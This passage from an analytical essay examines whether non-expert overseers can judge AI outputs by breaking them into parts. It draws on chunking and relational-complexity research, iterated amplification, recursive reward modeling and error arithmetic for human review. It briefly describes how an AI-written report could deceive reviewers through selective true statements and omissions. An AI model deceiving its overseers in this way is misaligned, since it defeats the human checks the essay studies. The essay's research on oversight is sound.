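Chess masters have usually played for years before anyone tests them, so it is hard to separate what they learned from any talent they began with. Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, avoided this problem by training SF, a student with an average memory. An experimenter read him random digits at one per second, and he repeated them back. The next list was one digit longer if he succeeded and one digit shorter if he failed. Over about two years and more than 250 hours of practice, his span rose from 7 digits to about 80. An earlier report, *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), reported a span of 79 digits after more than 230 hours.

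On the fourth day SF said he had reached his limit, but the next day he found a method and his span jumped. A good long-distance runner, he had begun to hear the digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later added ages and dates for digits that couldn't be times, so that 1943 became "near the end of World War II". Another student who never found such a method improved very little and gave up after a couple of weeks.

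The researchers tested whether the method was responsible. When they gave SF lists designed to contain no running times, his span dropped by about 20%. It might have dropped further, but he found ways to keep using the method, such as remembering 564 as a mile in 6:04 and noting that he had converted it. When they gave him lists made up entirely of running times, his span rose by 27%.

His working memory doesn't seem to have grown. He almost always coded the digits in groups of three or four, and he could rarely keep more than three or four of these groups in order without arranging them into larger groups. After three months of practice with digits, he could still repeat back only about six consonants, so the skill didn't transfer to letters.

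SF moved each group of digits into long-term memory as he went along, rather than holding all 80 in working memory in some compressed form. At any moment his working memory held only the few digits he was dealing with. When he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before answering, he lost almost nothing except the last group. By the end of the training he could recall more than 90% of all the digits from an hour's session, up from almost none at the start. Coding the groups took attention, so his span fell by 35% when he had to listen for a letter and repeat it after each group.

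Others have repeated the result, so the evidence doesn't rest on one exceptional student. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two more young adults with average memories who learned to reproduce lists of 80 to 90 digits through training based on Chase and Ericsson's theory.

### How much premise 2 can claim

The evidence supports premise 2 when people already know the material and have time to recognize and recode it. Chunking can then free room in working memory for other things, although it may save little when the chunks are short, and a chunk may take up more room than a single item. With practice over longer periods, people can use long-term memory to handle far more than working memory could hold.

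Overseers who lack the relevant knowledge can't count on this benefit. They probably have few chunks that fit the output, and SF's training suggests that acquiring them takes long practice with that particular kind of material. Someone who has to approve computer code one day and a biological analysis the next would need to learn each field's chunks separately.

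## How breaking up a task differs from chunking

Someone who lacks the chunks for a piece of work can still ask someone else to divide it up. Premise 3 is that dividing it does for a judge what chunking does for memory. Both let a small working memory handle a large amount of material, but Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, describe them as separate mechanisms with different drawbacks. They measure a decision's difficulty by its relational complexity, the number of variables a person must consider together to make it, and estimate that adults can manage about four.

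### Collapsing variables and dividing steps

Halford and colleagues use the term conceptual chunking for recoding a concept into fewer variables, usually just one. Their example is speed (v), which is distance (s) divided by time (t):

v = s / t

Thinking about the formula speed = distance / time requires relating three variables, while reading a speedometer requires only one, the position of the pointer. The pointer shows 60 km/h whether the car has covered 60 kilometers in an hour or one kilometer in a minute, so the driver can't use it to work out how distance and time are related. To work out that the speed quadruples if the distance doubles and the time halves, the driver has to go back to all three variables.

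A person therefore can't use the relations inside a chunk while treating it as one thing, but this frees capacity to relate the chunk to other things. Acceleration is the change in speed divided by time, and a student who thinks of speed as a single quantity can work with acceleration without thinking about distance. Once acceleration is a chunk too, force is mass times acceleration. Halford and colleagues think people can build up very complicated concepts this way without relating more than four variables at once.

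Unlike chunking, segmentation means dividing a task into steps that are each small enough to manage and doing them one after another, as people do when they count a pile of coins or add long numbers column by column. It requires a strategy, which a person can't work out without some understanding of how the task fits together.

A puzzle that the psychologist John Sweller analyzed shows why breaking up a task can be hard: "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" Everyone knows the days of the week, but most parts of the question mean little until the reader relates them to the others. The first step is to notice that five days after the day before yesterday is three days from now. If Friday is three days away, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Each step is easy once found, and Halford and colleagues note that people feel the strain most when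 planning the steps. People who can't see the structure of a task need someone to teach them the steps, as schools do with long addition.

Breaking up an AI output is segmentation in this sense. In the fly experiment, an overseer without training in biology could tell whether the program had averaged each fly's speeds before averaging across the group. But they probably would not have thought to ask, so someone who understood the analysis had to supply the question.

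Something more like chunking happens after the overseer checks a part. They usually carry forward a verdict or a short summary, such as "the averaging is fine", which has the same drawback as the speedometer. If they later need to know whether the speeds and the record of the light refer to the same video frames, the verdict won't help because it leaves out the frame numbers. An expert might be able to fill in such details from memory, but a non-expert has to open the part again and may not realize this is necessary, especially if an AI system wrote the summary.

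According to Halford and colleagues, people who can neither chunk a problem nor divide it can still fall back on a simpler picture of it, as when a researcher runs an experiment with three factors but analyzes them only two at a time. The researcher would get most of the results right but miss any effect that depended on all three factors together. An overseer relying on a simpler picture could likewise answer most questions correctly and have no sign that anything was missing.

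### What novices and experts gain from parts

Unlike a chess master's chunks, the parts into which someone else divides an AI output aren't built from the overseer's own experience. Research on teaching gives some idea of how much dividing material into parts can help people who lack experience. Much of this research comes from cognitive load theory, which holds that beginners learn poorly when they must relate too many new elements at once.

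Sweller, Pollock and Chandler (2002), in *Assimilating complex information*, tested a two-stage method in four experiments. Students first saw the elements of some complex material in isolation, so that they could take them in one by one. They then saw everything they needed to understand the material, including how the elements interact. A comparison group saw the full version both times. The two-stage method worked better, but only "for certain groups of learners".

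Later experiments suggest that the groups differ in what they already know. Blayney, Kalyuga and Sweller (2015), in *Using Cognitive Load Theory to Tailor Instruction to Levels of Accounting Students’ Expertise*, gave 171 first-year university students spreadsheet problems, such as working out how much material a company had to buy in February. One group filled in intermediate results first, which in that problem were the change in the stock of finished products, the number of units to make (123), and the material needed for them (6,150 kilograms). The other group had to enter the whole calculation as a single formula. Both groups could look at worked examples, and all the students then took a ten-question test.

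The researchers divided the students by their scores on a short pretest. The more knowledgeable students averaged 8.36 if they had practiced with whole formulas and 7.08 if they had practiced with the steps. The less knowledgeable students averaged 5.15 with whole formulas and 5.98 with the steps, but this difference could easily be due to chance. In an earlier study by the same team, where the students knew less at the start, novices did benefit from the steps. Blayney and colleagues suggest that the more knowledgeable students in the later study already knew the individual steps and needed to learn how those steps interact.

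Researchers have found the same reversal with other kinds of help. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports Tetzlaff and colleagues' meta-analysis of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. People with little prior knowledge learned about half a standard deviation more when they had a lot of support, while people with more knowledge learned a little over 0.4 standard deviations less. The support took many forms, so the figures don't isolate the effect of dividing material. They suggest, though, that small, explicit questions that suit a non-expert could hinder a specialist reviewing the same output.

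All these studies measured what people learned, and none asked them to find mistakes in somebody else's work. The accounting students also had two advantages that people overseeing decomposed AI work may lack. First, their steps came from a template made by people who knew accounting, so nobody tested whether novices could have found the steps themselves. Second, the students went on to combine the steps into a full answer, which overseers who judge only the parts never do. Blayney and colleagues warn that isolated elements may give only a partial understanding, which teachers can correct by presenting the full material afterwards.

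### Errors inside familiar units

Chunking helps people recall things by letting them recognize familiar units quickly. An overseer is looking for faults, and recognizing a unit quickly may lead them to move on before looking inside it.

Healy (1994), in *Letter detection*, reviewed experiments in which people read a text and circled every instance of a particular letter. Readers miss more letters in very common words such as "the" and "and" than in less common ones. Koriat and Greenberg (1994), in *The extraction of phrase structure during reading*, call this perhaps one of the most robust findings in reading research, and add that the effect is larger in better readers. Healy argues that readers miss these letters because they recognize a common word as a whole and move on to the next before they finish processing its letters. In one experiment, readers were much better at finding the ending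 "-ing" than at finding the n inside it.

Koriat and Greenberg have a different explanation. They think readers first use small grammatical words to work out a sentence's structure, then attend to the words that carry most of the meaning. Readers miss fewer letters in "the" when it carries a contrast, as in asking whether someone means *the* president, which supports this explanation. However, *Letter detection* also accepts that grammar and meaning play a part, and Healy had earlier found the effect in scrambled text, where the words have no grammatical role. Both explanations imply that people can overlook details in whatever they treat as routine.

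Concentrating harder may not solve the problem. In *Mind wandering in text comprehension under dual-task conditions*, people found fewer letters when their minds wandered, but the gap between common and other words stayed the same. The researchers suggest that the mental representation of a common word may not contain much detail about its letters.

But missing a letter in a correctly spelled word is not the same as missing an error. Krueger (1989) reports in *Detection of intraword and interword letter repetition* that when Healy misspelled the words, people no longer missed more letters in the common ones. Krueger also reviews experiments in which people detected misspellings better in familiar texts than in unfamiliar ones. So familiarity can also make errors easier to notice, which is one reason to want experts as reviewers.

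Other faults do escape skilled readers. *Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender and Number Agreement* describes research by Staub and colleagues in which people often failed to notice that a short word such as "of" or "to" was missing or repeated. When they missed the error, their eye movements showed no disruption either. This may be because readers automatically correct the text to what the writer probably meant. If so, the most dangerous errors in an AI output may be those that leave a familiar pattern intact. The shifted frame numbers in the fly laboratory were such an error, because the legs still alternated on the plot as the researcher expected.

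A reviewer might examine a step of an analysis more thoroughly when it is shown alone than when it appears in the middle of a long report. Healy and two colleagues found that people missed more letters in common words when two to four words were in view, but not when they saw one word at a time. They think that seeing the next word leads readers to move on, and that without it people keep looking at the current word. Applying this to reviewers is an analogy, since nobody in these experiments reviewed an analysis, but the result gives some support to decomposition for a reason unrelated to chunking.

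Krueger asked students whether a letter appeared in both of two adjacent words, as I does in INFORM and ADVICE. They were less accurate with common words than with scrambled versions of the same letters. When the repeated letter was within a single word, they were faster with real words than with scrambled ones, and about as accurate. Krueger concluded that familiar words make it harder to compare letters between words but don't block access to the letters within each word. Presenting items one at a time would not remove this difficulty. Many checks on whether parts of an output fit together are similar comparisons, in which a detail of one part has to match a detail of another.

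Chunks in memory may also be hard to take apart. In *Buy One, Get the Rest Free*, Ertas and Gunseli (2026) had people learn four groups of three colors and then remember displays of six colors that included some of these groups. After a cue to one color, people reported another from the same group faster than one from outside it, even when the second color came from the same group only 28% of the time and attending to the whole group was a disadvantage. A related drawback appears in medicine, where less experienced students sometimes recall specific cases better than seasoned practitioners do, according to *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects* (2012).

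### Why a written record is not enough

A defender of premise 3 could object that most of this concerns memory, while an AI output is written down, so an overseer's limited memory may not matter.

Halford and colleagues distinguish between storing information and processing it. A person adding 79 and 86 mentally has to store the result for the units while adding the tens, and writing it down removes that burden. But even with both digits on paper, the person still has to process the 9 and the 6 together to get 15. This is trivial in written addition because each step involves at most two digits and a carried 1.

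Other tasks remain hard even when all the information is in view. Halford and colleagues give this example: "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." Readers struggle with it even when they can reread it, because they have to work out who saw, who met and who slept all at once. The same content is easy to follow as "The man saw the girl. The girl met the boy. The boy slept," but only someone who has already understood the original can split it this way.

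Andrews and Halford separated these two kinds of difficulty in an experiment with young children. They gave the children rules for stacking colored blocks, such as "red above green" and "green above blue". The children found it easier to build the tower than to say beforehand whether the red block or the blue one would be higher. They could build by following one rule at a time, but to predict, they had to combine two. The researchers then varied how many relations the children had to consider in one decision. The number of relations accounted for most of the differences in performance, and beyond that, it made no significant difference whether the children were building or predicting.

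The layout of a record can reduce the work of relating its parts. Researchers on teaching use the term split attention for having to search for matching information in separate places, such as a diagram and the text that explains it. In *Investigating the split attention effect in computer based assessment*, adults solved geometry problems on a screen faster when related information was placed together, especially if they already knew more about the subject. This suggests that a review tool should put the two steps an overseer is comparing next to each other, even when they belong to separate parts.

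The evidence on split attention is less settled than it once seemed. Zhang (2024), in *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?*, notes that meta-analyses support the effect but several recent studies failed to replicate it. Most studies that measured cognitive load also did not confirm that separated material increases it. Putting related information together may therefore help for a simpler reason, such as reducing search time.

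### What remains of premise 3

Premise 3 is mostly wrong as a claim about how the mind works. Chunking depends on a person's own knowledge of the material, while decomposition is meant to help someone who lacks that knowledge. The premise is still plausible in a more modest form, in which non-experts can judge well-chosen parts better than the whole because each judgment involves fewer variables. In that case, much of the expertise the overseer lacks has to come from the person or system that chooses the parts, and the overseer usually can't tell from the parts alone whether they were chosen well.

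The modest version also implies that overseers need to be able to reopen a part after approving it, since they can't know in advance which of its details will matter later. They also need to be asked how the parts relate, and some of those questions may involve too many variables for anyone to answer in one step. Whether someone can divide such a question further depends on the structure of the output, which careful presentation can't change.

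## When a whole can be judged from its parts

According to premise 4, a whole is sound if its parts are sound and fit together, and a judge can assess the parts and their fit separately. This works well for spelling. A document has no spelling mistakes if none of its pages has any, so a hundred people could check one page each. It works less well for contradictions, because two pages can each make sense and still contradict each other. Whether a question can be divided depends on which pieces of information someone has to consider together to answer it.

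### Variables that interact

A task can be long without being complex. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each one involves only the next pea and the total so far. Halford and colleagues therefore measure a task's relational complexity by the number of variables a person must consider together at its most demanding step. They assume the person uses the easiest strategy available to humans.

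Variables interact when the effect of one depends on another, and they then have to be considered together. Halford and colleagues give the example of choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money someone has, it involves two variables, money and restaurant. The importance of the occasion may also matter, but mostly to people with plenty of money, so separate rules about money and importance won't predict the choice. Hunger might be a fourth variable, if it makes people spend more freely except when they are very poor.

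The number of things in a sentence is a poor guide to its complexity. *Separating Relational from Item Load Effects in Paired Recognition* (Phillips and Niki, 2002) uses the example "John owns a house and a car and a cat." The sentence mentions four things, but a reader can split it into three statements about what John owns without losing any meaning.

### Splitting a relation and rejoining it

Halford and colleagues propose a test for whether a relation can be divided. Split it into smaller relations, join them together again, and compare the result with the original. If the two are identical, nobody needs to consider all the variables at once. The researchers' example starts with three facts:

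- John played tennis at the school.
- John played soccer at the park.
- Mark played soccer at the park.

Each fact relates a person, a game and a place. Splitting the facts at the game produces two lists of pairs. The first list pairs people with the games they played: John–tennis, John–soccer and Mark–soccer. The second pairs games with the places where people played them: tennis–school and soccer–park. Matching each pair in the first list with every pair in the second that has the same game returns the three original facts and nothing else, because people played each game in only one place.

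Adding a fourth fact, that Mark also played soccer at the school, leaves the first list unchanged because it already includes Mark–soccer, but the second list gains soccer–school. Rejoining the lists now produces five statements.

| Statement after rejoining | One of the four facts? |
|---|---|
| John played tennis at the school | Yes |
| John played soccer at the park | Yes |
| John played soccer at the school | No |
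| Mark played soccer at the park | Yes |
| Mark played soccer at the school | Yes |

Both lists are accurate, but combining them can produce a false statement. Splitting the facts at the person or the place instead also produces false statements. Even someone who checked "John played soccer at the school" against all three possible lists of pairs would find each pair confirmed, because John played soccer, somebody played soccer at the school, and John played something at the school, which was tennis.

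One way around this is to name each event. If "event 1" stands for John playing tennis at the school, then the pairs event 1–John, event 1–tennis and event 1–school keep all the information. Halford and colleagues answer that whoever assigns the names still has to take in all three variables. Similarly, if an expert or an AI system labels a combination of parts "compatible", the overseer has only one label to read, but the expert or system has already made the difficult judgment.

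The test shows whether a division could work in principle, but an overseer can't simply run it on an AI output because it requires a complete list of the facts.

Juan Pascual-Leone objected that the theory is too flexible because, when people manage a task that looks too complex, the theory's defenders can always say that those people chunked or divided it. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, Halford and his coauthors reply that people can't process interacting information one piece at a time. They add that researchers need independent evidence of how people do a task before rating its complexity.

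One of their examples is checking whether 4/8 equals 12/24. This relates four numbers, but a person can work out that each fraction is 0.5 and then compare the two results. To plan these steps, or to see why they are valid, the person still has to understand how all four numbers are related. They also return to the puzzle about the days of the week, which becomes much easier when written as x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, with Sunday as day 1. The hard part is recognizing that the puzzle and the equation are the same problem.

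### A fault that no pair of settings reveals

Suppose an AI system writes the checkout program for an online shop. The shop offers three discounts, which the program subtracts from the original price: 40% for students, 35% during a sale and 30% with a coupon. Staff can turn each discount on or off, and the shop requires that no price fall below zero. The table shows what happens to an item that costs $100.

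| Discounts turned on | Total discount | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $100 |
| Student | 40% | $60 |
| Sale | 35% | $65 |
| Coupon | 30% | $70 |
| Student and sale | 75% | $25 |
| Student and coupon | 70% | $30 |
| Sale and coupon | 65% | $35 |
| All three | 105% | −$5 |

If three reviewers each check one pair of discounts, all three will correctly report that their pair works. But a student who uses a coupon during a sale gets the item free and is owed $5. The seven acceptable rows include every combination of settings for any two discounts, so rejoining the acceptable pairs would allow all eight rows, including the faulty one.

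Premise 4 can cover this example only if "fit" includes how all three discounts work together, not just whether each pair of parts fits.

With only three settings, a reviewer can try all eight combinations, but a program with 20 such settings has more than a million, even though it has only 190 pairs of settings. It is better to ask whether the discounts can ever add up to more than 100%, which replaces three variables with a single total and reveals the fault immediately. So a program that can't be checked in pairs may still be easy to check another way, but the reviewer needs to know enough about how the discounts combine to ask the right question.

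### How many interacting variables people can judge

Some questions have no such shortcut, so an overseer has to consider all the variables at once. Halford and colleagues (1998) describe an earlier survey in which 30 academic staff and graduate students, all experienced with statistical interactions, named the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way.

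Halford and three other researchers later tested what people could do, in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). In each problem, participants had to complete a description to match bar graphs of made-up data on an everyday topic. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way interaction, a third variable would affect how much stronger the preference was. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to this kind of data.

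The researchers wanted to make sure that harder problems did not simply contain more to read. Every variable had two values, so a two-way interaction needed four bars and a three-way interaction needed eight. They therefore compared each three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, which also had eight bars and about the same amount of text. Likewise, they compared four-way problems with pairs of three-way problems.

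Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way ones. They also became less confident as the problems grew more complex. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news article about the study, quotes comments including "I kept losing information."

Participants could look at the graphs alongside the descriptions while they worked, so they did not have to memorize the data. This supports the earlier point that a written record doesn't remove the limit on how much a person can relate at once. The participants were also experienced at interpreting interactions, and non-experts would probably do worse.

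The study doesn't establish that the limit is exactly four variables. It used one kind of problem, and participants might have managed more with practice or a better display of the data. The researchers also changed their counting method between 1998, when they included the outcome as a variable and so counted four variables in a three-way interaction, and 2005, when they counted four in a four-way interaction. By the earlier method, anyone who solved a four-way problem was relating five variables.

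Workers who face too many variables may get stuck or fall back on a simpler version of the task. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford considers this a particular problem under time pressure and when circumstances combine in unusual ways. For a reviewer, getting stuck is safer, because it will probably lead them to ask for help.

### Whether the limit is really about memory

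Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4*, questioned whether there is a separate limit on relations. He noted that Halford's theory put this limit at about four, the same as the limit on storage, but that the theory didn't explain why the two should match. He suggested that they are a single limit. In his view, remembering a list already involves relating its items to something, such as their order or the display in which they appeared. People can reason while remembering other things because they only need to keep in mind a pointer to the stored material.

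Halford, Phillips and Wilson (2001), in *Processing capacity limits are not explained by storage limits*, replied that two limits could easily both be four by coincidence, because the number is so small. They still distinguished storing information from processing it, and added that someone who understands a relation can use it to work out a missing part. For example, if 4 is to 2 as some number is to 3, that number must be 6. But someone who remembers apple, banana and pear cannot work out that the fourth fruit on the list was an orange.

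They also suggested why the limit is so low. In their neural network model, the number of units needed to relate k things grows as n^(k+1), where n is the number of units that represent each thing. If n is 10, relating two things takes about 1,000 units, relating four takes 100,000, and relating five takes a million. This growth could explain a low limit, but the figures come from the model, not from measurements of the brain.

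Phillips and Niki tried to separate the two kinds of load in a series of brain-imaging experiments. Participants studied pairs of items and then said whether a test pair had been on the list. There were three kinds of list:

- AB, CD
- AB, CD, EF
- AB, AD, CB

The second list has the most items. The third has only four different items, but its pairs overlap, so knowing that a pair begins with A isn't enough to identify it. If load depended only on the number of items, the third list should have been no harder than the second. While people studied the lists, activity in certain brain areas, mostly on the right side, increased when the pairs overlapped but not when there were just more items. This held for Japanese characters, numbers and abstract shapes.

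The evidence is limited because the brain scans in the first experiment came from only six people, and overlapping pairs had little effect on errors or response times. The results suggest that relations place their own demands on the brain, but not that reviewers would make more mistakes when parts overlap. The dispute has limited importance for oversight, since both sides think people can relate only about four things at once.

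### Parts that are nearly separate

Reviewing an output in parts can still be useful when the parts affect one another a little. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, who later studied chess players with Chase, called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run.

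Simon illustrated this with a building whose well-insulated rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If some places start out warmer than others, the cubicles within a room soon reach about the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. We can ignore the other rooms when predicting a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes. For a prediction over several days, we need to know the average temperature of each room but not of each cubicle.

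If an AI output has this structure, an overseer can examine one part closely while relying on short summaries of the others. Programmers aim for this structure when they divide software into modules that exchange as little information as possible.

Simon also used a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why so many complex systems might be built this way. Both made watches with about 1,000 parts and often had to stop to answer the telephone. Whenever Tempus put down an unfinished watch, it fell apart and he had to start again. Hora built stable units of about ten parts, combined ten of these into a larger unit, and assembled the watch from ten of the larger units. When he was interrupted, he lost only his work on the current unit.

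Suppose a watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. The chance of adding ten parts without interruption is 0.99^10, or about 90%. For 1,000 parts it is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. Simon calculated that Tempus would take thousands of times as long as Hora to finish a watch. He concluded that complex systems develop much faster when they can be built from stable intermediate parts, so we should expect to see many such systems.

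This gives some reason to hope that large AI outputs will often have natural divisions, but doesn't guarantee that they will. METR's long tasks, for example, are by definition ones that can't be trivially split up. A part can also be stable without being correct. One of Hora's units could hold together and still contain a wheel with the wrong number of teeth.

Even a connection that carries little information between parts can cause a serious error. In the fly laboratory, the error that shifts every label could arise between two programs that exchange only frame numbers. A nearly decomposable output has few such connections, so an overseer may be able to check them all.

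### Checking each step and understanding the whole

Mathematicians faced a related problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions share a color. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand configurations, too many for anyone to verify by hand.

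In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person could look over the whole argument and verify it. Nobody could do this with the four-color proof, so accepting it meant relying partly on empirical evidence that the computer had worked correctly.

O. Bradley Bassler later distinguished two kinds of surveyability in *The Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (2006). A proof is locally surveyable if a person can go through each of its steps in some order, and globally surveyable if a person can understand it as a whole. A student might verify every line of a long proof without seeing why the theorem is true, while an expert might understand the overall plan without checking every line.

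If the aim is only to establish that a theorem is true, checking every step of its proof is enough. In a fully formal proof, each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and nothing later can make a valid step invalid. A computer can therefore check the proof, as one did for the four-color theorem in 2005, when Georges Gonthier completed a formal version. Formal proofs are thus close to an ideal case for premise 4, though somebody still has to confirm that the stated theorem is the one people wanted to prove.

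Most AI outputs don't come with rules like these. The agent in the fly laboratory could have read its data correctly, calculated the fly's average speed correctly and saved the result in the right format. An overseer who checked only those steps wouldn't learn that the agent should have used the other flies too. Checking each step can reveal mistakes in it, but the overseer also needs some understanding of the whole to know which steps should be there.

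### What a review of the parts can miss

At least four important properties depend on the whole output, and an overseer has to check for them even after approving every part:

- Consistency requires all the parts to agree. A report with 50 sections has 1,225 pairs of sections to compare, and even that may not be enough. "Ann is taller than Beth," "Beth is taller than Carol" and "Carol is taller than Ann" can't all be true, although any two of them can.
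- Omissions are hard to find by inspecting parts, because the missing material isn't in any of them. The overseer needs a separate idea of what the output should contain, such as a list of all the flies in the experiment.
- An output can also fail to serve its purpose. An analysis might measure correctly how fast flies walk when the biologist wanted to know how often they turn.
- Deception can work through the selection and arrangement of true statements. A report on a new drug might accurately describe five successful trials and leave out two that failed. Someone looking for a lie in each paragraph wouldn't find one, and decomposition has failed on deception tasks in experiments with human judges.

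## Recursive decomposition: the procedure, its cost and its errors

According to premise 5, people can keep dividing an output until a non-expert can judge each part, and can then combine the verdicts without much loss. This can fail even when the output divides cleanly, because a large output requires hundreds of judgments and people will get some of them wrong.

### The procedure

Recursive decomposition can be written as a short program that calls itself:

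```
judge(part):
    if the overseer can judge part directly:
        return the overseer's verdict
    pieces = divide(part)
    verdicts = judge(piece) for each piece
    return judge_combination(part, pieces, verdicts)
```

A leaf is a part that the overseer judges directly. The last line is the combination step, in which the overseer decides whether parts that passed individually also form a sound whole. In the fly experiment, if the averaging was still too hard to judge after a first division, someone could divide it again into averaging within each fly and averaging across flies.

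People still have to make the hardest decisions in the program, which are how to choose the pieces and when a part is small enough. An overseer who wrongly thinks they understand a part won't divide it further, and so will miss the fault that the division would have exposed. Another assumption of the program is that every division makes the work easier, which isn't true of a relation like the one between the three shop discounts.

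### Amplification, reward modeling and factored cognition

AI researchers first proposed this procedure for training models, not for reviewing finished work. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that are too big for one person to perform or judge, such as designing a transit system. In its method, iterated amplification, a person receives a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help to answer it. A copy of the model being trained answers the subquestion. After several rounds, the person answers the original question, and the model learns to predict that answer.

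At first the model answers at random, so the person can only answer questions that need no help. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and so on. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of the person.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned them almost as quickly as one trained directly on the correct answers. But a hand-written program chose the subquestions, and the researchers acknowledged that the experiments provided no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

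Amplification may also leave an overseer with no tree of smaller answers to inspect for a particular output. The subquestions serve only to produce training data, and the finished model answers in one go, possibly by a completely different method.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) applied recursion to evaluation in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In their proposal, called recursive reward modeling, a user trains agents through feedback, much as in RLHF. When the results become too complex for the user to evaluate alone, agents the user has already trained help evaluate the next agent.

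Recursive decomposition rests on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues gave yes-or-no questions as an exception, since checking a bare "yes" can be as hard as answering the question. They thought the assumption would hold if the user also asked for an explanation. The same problem can arise when judgments are combined if the overseer receives only a "yes" for each part, which is a reason to pass the judges' explanations up the tree with their verdicts.

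Ought, a nonprofit research organization, studied whether people could solve hard problems through many small, mostly self-contained pieces of work, which it called factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists several tools it built for this research, including Mosaic, a prototype web app for dividing questions recursively.

Factored cognition is more demanding than an ordinary division of labor because each piece must be self-contained, meaning that somebody can complete it without knowing about the larger task. *AGISF Week 4*, notes from a 2023 course on AI safety, offers the Moon landings as evidence that decomposition works, because nobody could have reached the Moon alone. But the engineers knew they were building a spacecraft, so their work wasn't self-contained in this sense. The notes' evidence against decomposition is a 1999 online chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat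 a large group of amateurs, even though strong players were coordinating the group's moves.

### Counting the judgments

Suppose each division produces four parts and there are four levels of division. This gives 4⁴ = 256 leaves and 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 combination steps, or 341 judgments in all. At five minutes each, they would take one person about 28 hours. Enough people working in parallel could finish in 25 minutes, with one round for the leaves and four for the combination steps.

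Dividing the output into more parts at a time reduces the number of combination steps, as the table shows for the same 256 leaves.

| Parts per division | Levels of division | Combination steps | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 255 | 511 |
| 4 | 4 | 85 | 341 |
| 16 | 2 | 17 | 273 |

To get the saving in the last row, someone has to decide whether 16 parts fit together, but people can relate only about four things at once.

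If each judgment is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance that all 341 are right is 0.99³⁴¹, or about 3%. Giving each question to three people and taking the majority verdict helps a great deal. The majority is right with probability

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

and 0.9997³⁴¹ is about 90%. The review now needs 1,023 judgments. It also depends heavily on how good the judges are. If each is right 95% of the time, the chance that every majority verdict is right is only about 8%.

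The three judges probably don't err independently, because they see the same material and may lack the same knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that some programming languages count from zero will probably miss the shifted frame numbers in the fly laboratory, and so will two other judges who don't know it. Suppose each judge is still right 99% of the time, but a tenth of each judge's mistakes are shared by all three. The chance that all 341 majority verdicts are right then falls from 90% to about 65%. Adding more judges who lack the same knowledge could not raise it above 71%.

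This is a reason to choose judges with different backgrounds, or to have them check the same part in different ways.

### Missed faults and false alarms

A review can reach the right decision without getting every judgment right. Suppose an output has a single fault, visible in one leaf, and the overseer rejects the output if anyone objects to any part of it. The person judging that leaf will catch the fault 99% of the time, and a wrong objection to another part won't change the decision to reject. If the fault is also visible in the combination step above, the output is accepted only if both judges miss it, which would happen once in 10,000 reviews if their mistakes were independent.

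But a sound output has to pass all 341 judgments. If each judgment has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a sound output will draw between three and four false alarms on average and pass only 3% of the time. This review would reject nearly every output, sound or faulty, so the overseer would learn very little from a rejection.

Rechecking only the parts that someone objects to would take fewer judgments. If two more people look at each of these parts and the majority decides, a sound output needs about seven extra judgments on average and passes about 93% of the time. This doesn't reduce missed faults, because nobody rechecks a part that the first judge approved. An overseer who is more worried about missed faults should use the extra judgments on the parts where a mistake would do the most damage.

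### Guarantees that allow for human mistakes

Computer scientists study a similar problem in interactive proofs, where a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The classical theory assumes that the verifier does every check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces this verifier with a person who sometimes makes mistakes. Its method uses a series of checks on one claim rather than a tree, but it shows what a reviewer would need to know to put a limit on both kinds of error.

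In the main example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer first lists every requirement the schedule must meet, for example that no two sessions with the same speaker overlap. The organizer then picks requirements at random and uses the original records to check whether the schedule meets them. If there are J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each check has at least a 1/J chance of picking a broken one.

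Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person does it correctly, which here is 1 − 1/J. Let c be the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. The chance that a false claim passes the check in practice is then at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The organizer rejects the schedule as soon as a check fails and accepts it once the product of the q̄ values for the passed checks falls to a chosen limit, such as 5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim is then no higher than this limit, whatever answers the AI system gives. They calculate a minimum chance of accepting a true claim by multiplying, over all the checks, the chance that the AI system answers adequately and the chance that the person does the check correctly.

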